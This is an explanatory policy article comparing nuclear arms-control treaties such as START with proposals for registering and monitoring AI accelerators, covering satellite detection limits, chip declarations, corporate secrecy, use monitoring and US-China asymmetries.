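Satellites can help check a list of accelerators only at large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten put the minimum at about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s. Above that, a data centre's cooling equipment looks out of place for the size of the building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container.

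The limit rests mainly on one analysis, in which an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies can probably do better. But even a site near the limit would matter, because 10,000 H100s running at a third of their top speed could do about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, more than twice the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Koopmanschap and Barten also say that if a government hid a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, outsiders could not be sure of finding it.

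The opening list is a bigger problem. START I's negotiators could compare declarations with decades of intelligence on missile bases, but Scher and Thiergart point out that nobody has kept a central record of the millions of accelerators already sold. Using Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million chips, Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that researchers had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million were in China, and 3.4 million belonged to smaller or unknown owners. They expect that investigators could trace many of these but that around a million would still be missing. Most chips with known owners had not been located either, since Epoch AI had identified the sites of only about 15 percent of the chips.

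Scher and colleagues propose that each government find its own country's chips through mandatory reporting, sales records, police investigations and interviews with data-centre technicians. They admit that a government could sabotage its own search, in which case other parties would depend on intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites.

Hidden missiles became less dangerous as they aged, which helped to make up for gaps in START I's opening declaration. Accelerators wear out faster, so gaps in a chip list should close sooner, but better training methods make the surviving chips more useful. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two-thirds a year. If a third of a hidden stock failed each year and its owner had the newest methods, the remaining chips could train about twice as many models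 of that ability as the full stock could a year earlier. The owner would fall behind developers who kept buying chips, but chip failures would do little to stop it from breaking a treaty that banned models above a certain ability.

### Companies and their secrets

Companies own most accelerators, whereas governments owned almost all the weapons covered by the arms treaties and could order their own officers to report them. Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent, because it also covers private industry and Congress passed a law in 1998 to make American companies comply. They would let companies keep their chips, though owners of small clusters might have to move theirs into larger data centres and use them remotely.

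Companies may object more to what they would have to reveal. In Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), Yao Xu and Li Chenyao criticise a draft American export rule that the press reported on and the government withdrew in March 2026. They say foreign buyers of more than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have had to disclose their business model, their customers and the design of their AI models, and American officials could have inspected servers and operating logs in other countries. Yao and Li call this "largely one-way transparency" and a challenge to the host country's sovereignty.

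A register modelled on START would require much less, mainly the site, type, number and serial numbers of the chips, and both sides would have to provide it. Even these figures could show competitors how fast a company was expanding. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests sharing only totals for data centres and cloud computing, but inspectors can't check a national total by visiting one building. New START avoided this problem by giving governments figures for each base while the public saw only the totals. A chip treaty could do the same, although the risk of a leak would grow with the number of governments that received the lists.

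### What the chips are doing, and for whom

A data centre's location does not show what its chips compute, just as a launcher's location did not show how many warheads its missile carried. New START's inspectors could partly fill that gap by occasionally counting warheads, because loading extra warheads across a whole force is slow. Occasional inspections would be less useful for data centres, which can switch within minutes from answering users' questions to training a new model.

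Scher and colleagues therefore want continuous monitoring inside declared sites, with inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. Scher and Thiergart describe a simpler physical limit. Operators could link chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside it. The chips could still run finished models for users but could not efficiently train a large one together. Inspectors could check the cables much as they checked New START's converted launch tubes, though a government could dispute whether the change was enough, as Russia did with the tubes.

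*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) treats locating chips and checking their use as separate tasks, and notes that checking use depends on how much of the world's stock has been located. It also predicts that a cheater with a small secret data centre would want to use monitored clusters too, because those clusters have most of the computing power. Checks on declared sites would therefore make cheating harder even if some chips stayed hidden.

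Remote use of chips has no parallel in the arms treaties. Yao and Li cite press reports that the company Megaspeed bought chips through subsidiaries in Malaysia, installed them there and rented their computing power to foreign customers. Those chips would appear as Malaysian in a register of locations, whoever used them. To show how much computing power a country's developers had, the register would also need to list large customers, which cloud companies would be reluctant to reveal. If every party monitored computing in the same way, the customer's nationality would matter less.

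### Lists that could help an attacker

A list of sites can help an enemy choose targets. Russia objected to reporting its bombers' locations during the war in Ukraine for this reason, and the same objection may apply to accelerators as armed forces come to depend on them. Harack and colleagues expect militaries to refuse to reveal the locations of all their chips, and note that the information could help a hacker even in peacetime. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that data on location or computing capacity could reveal other strategic secrets.

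Scher and colleagues' draft calls for gathering chips into fewer places, partly so that other states could disable them more easily if a party broke the agreement. A government that feared such an attack would have a reason to keep some chips off the list.

Listing the largest commercial sites would add little danger, since satellites can find them and many owners advertise them. Smaller sites and military sites are harder. New START let a state name only a geographic region when a bomber was abroad, and a signed reply from a chip could likewise confirm only its general area. Harack and colleagues suggest hardware that would let others monitor chips without learning exactly where they are. But inspectors could not visit those chips, so the other side would have to trust the hardware completely.

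A chip treaty might therefore also need an exception for crises like START I's.

### Unequal holdings

The United States and the Soviet Union declared similar numbers of missiles and bombers in 1990, so each side got about as much information as it gave. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, only about 5 percent of accelerators are in China, while five American companies hold most of the world's AI computing power. The United States would therefore disclose far more than China in a similar exchange of accelerator data.

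Unequal holdings alone need not prevent an exchange, since CFE states with very different armies sent one another the same kind of lists. But the smaller holder can have more to hide. Harack and colleagues point out that inspections might expose a state that had exaggerated its strength. An honest Chinese list would also show how many accelerators Huawei makes and how many smuggled Nvidia chips are in use. The United States could use the first figure to adjust its export controls and the second to find the smugglers. China would have little reason to declare smuggled chips unless Washington promised not to use the data for these purposes.

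American officials have so far kept talks on AI transparency separate from chip export controls. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China warn each other of serious AI incidents, and said that moving "from opaque to more transparency" was very important. He presented this as a channel for communication, not a treaty, and the American trade representative said that chip export controls were not part of the talks, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

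After Xi's visit to Washington that month, both governments said they would set up the channel and hold a dialogue on AI in November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that China's statement gave few details. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in November the two leaders also agreed that humans should stay in control of major military decisions involving AI, but that neither side explained how this would work.

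None of these reported steps involves exchanging data on accelerators. The incident channel is closer to the 1988 agreement on missile launches, under which each side sends one narrow kind of message.

### The least that could work

No government has tried a chip register between rivals, so the minimum has to come from the treaties and the proposals. It would probably include:

- **An opening list of large sites**, with the type, number and serial numbers of their chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries could start with sites above 100,000 H100s and then add those above 10,000, which is about as far down as satellites can help.
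- **Production records from every major chipmaker**, including China's, so that new accelerators enter the list before they leave the supply chain.
- **A message before each large shipment and another on arrival**, with a deadline short enough to expose a missing crate.
- **Proof of identity from installed chips**, backed by short-notice visits to a random sample of them.
- **A right to inspect suspicious sites that nobody has declared**, to look for unlisted chips.
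- **Rules on who may see the data and for what purpose**, including whether a government may use it to enforce export controls.

This would cover only where the chips are. An agreement that limited training would also need checks on their use and on remote customers.

Even the smaller scheme depends on each government honestly policing its own companies. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.
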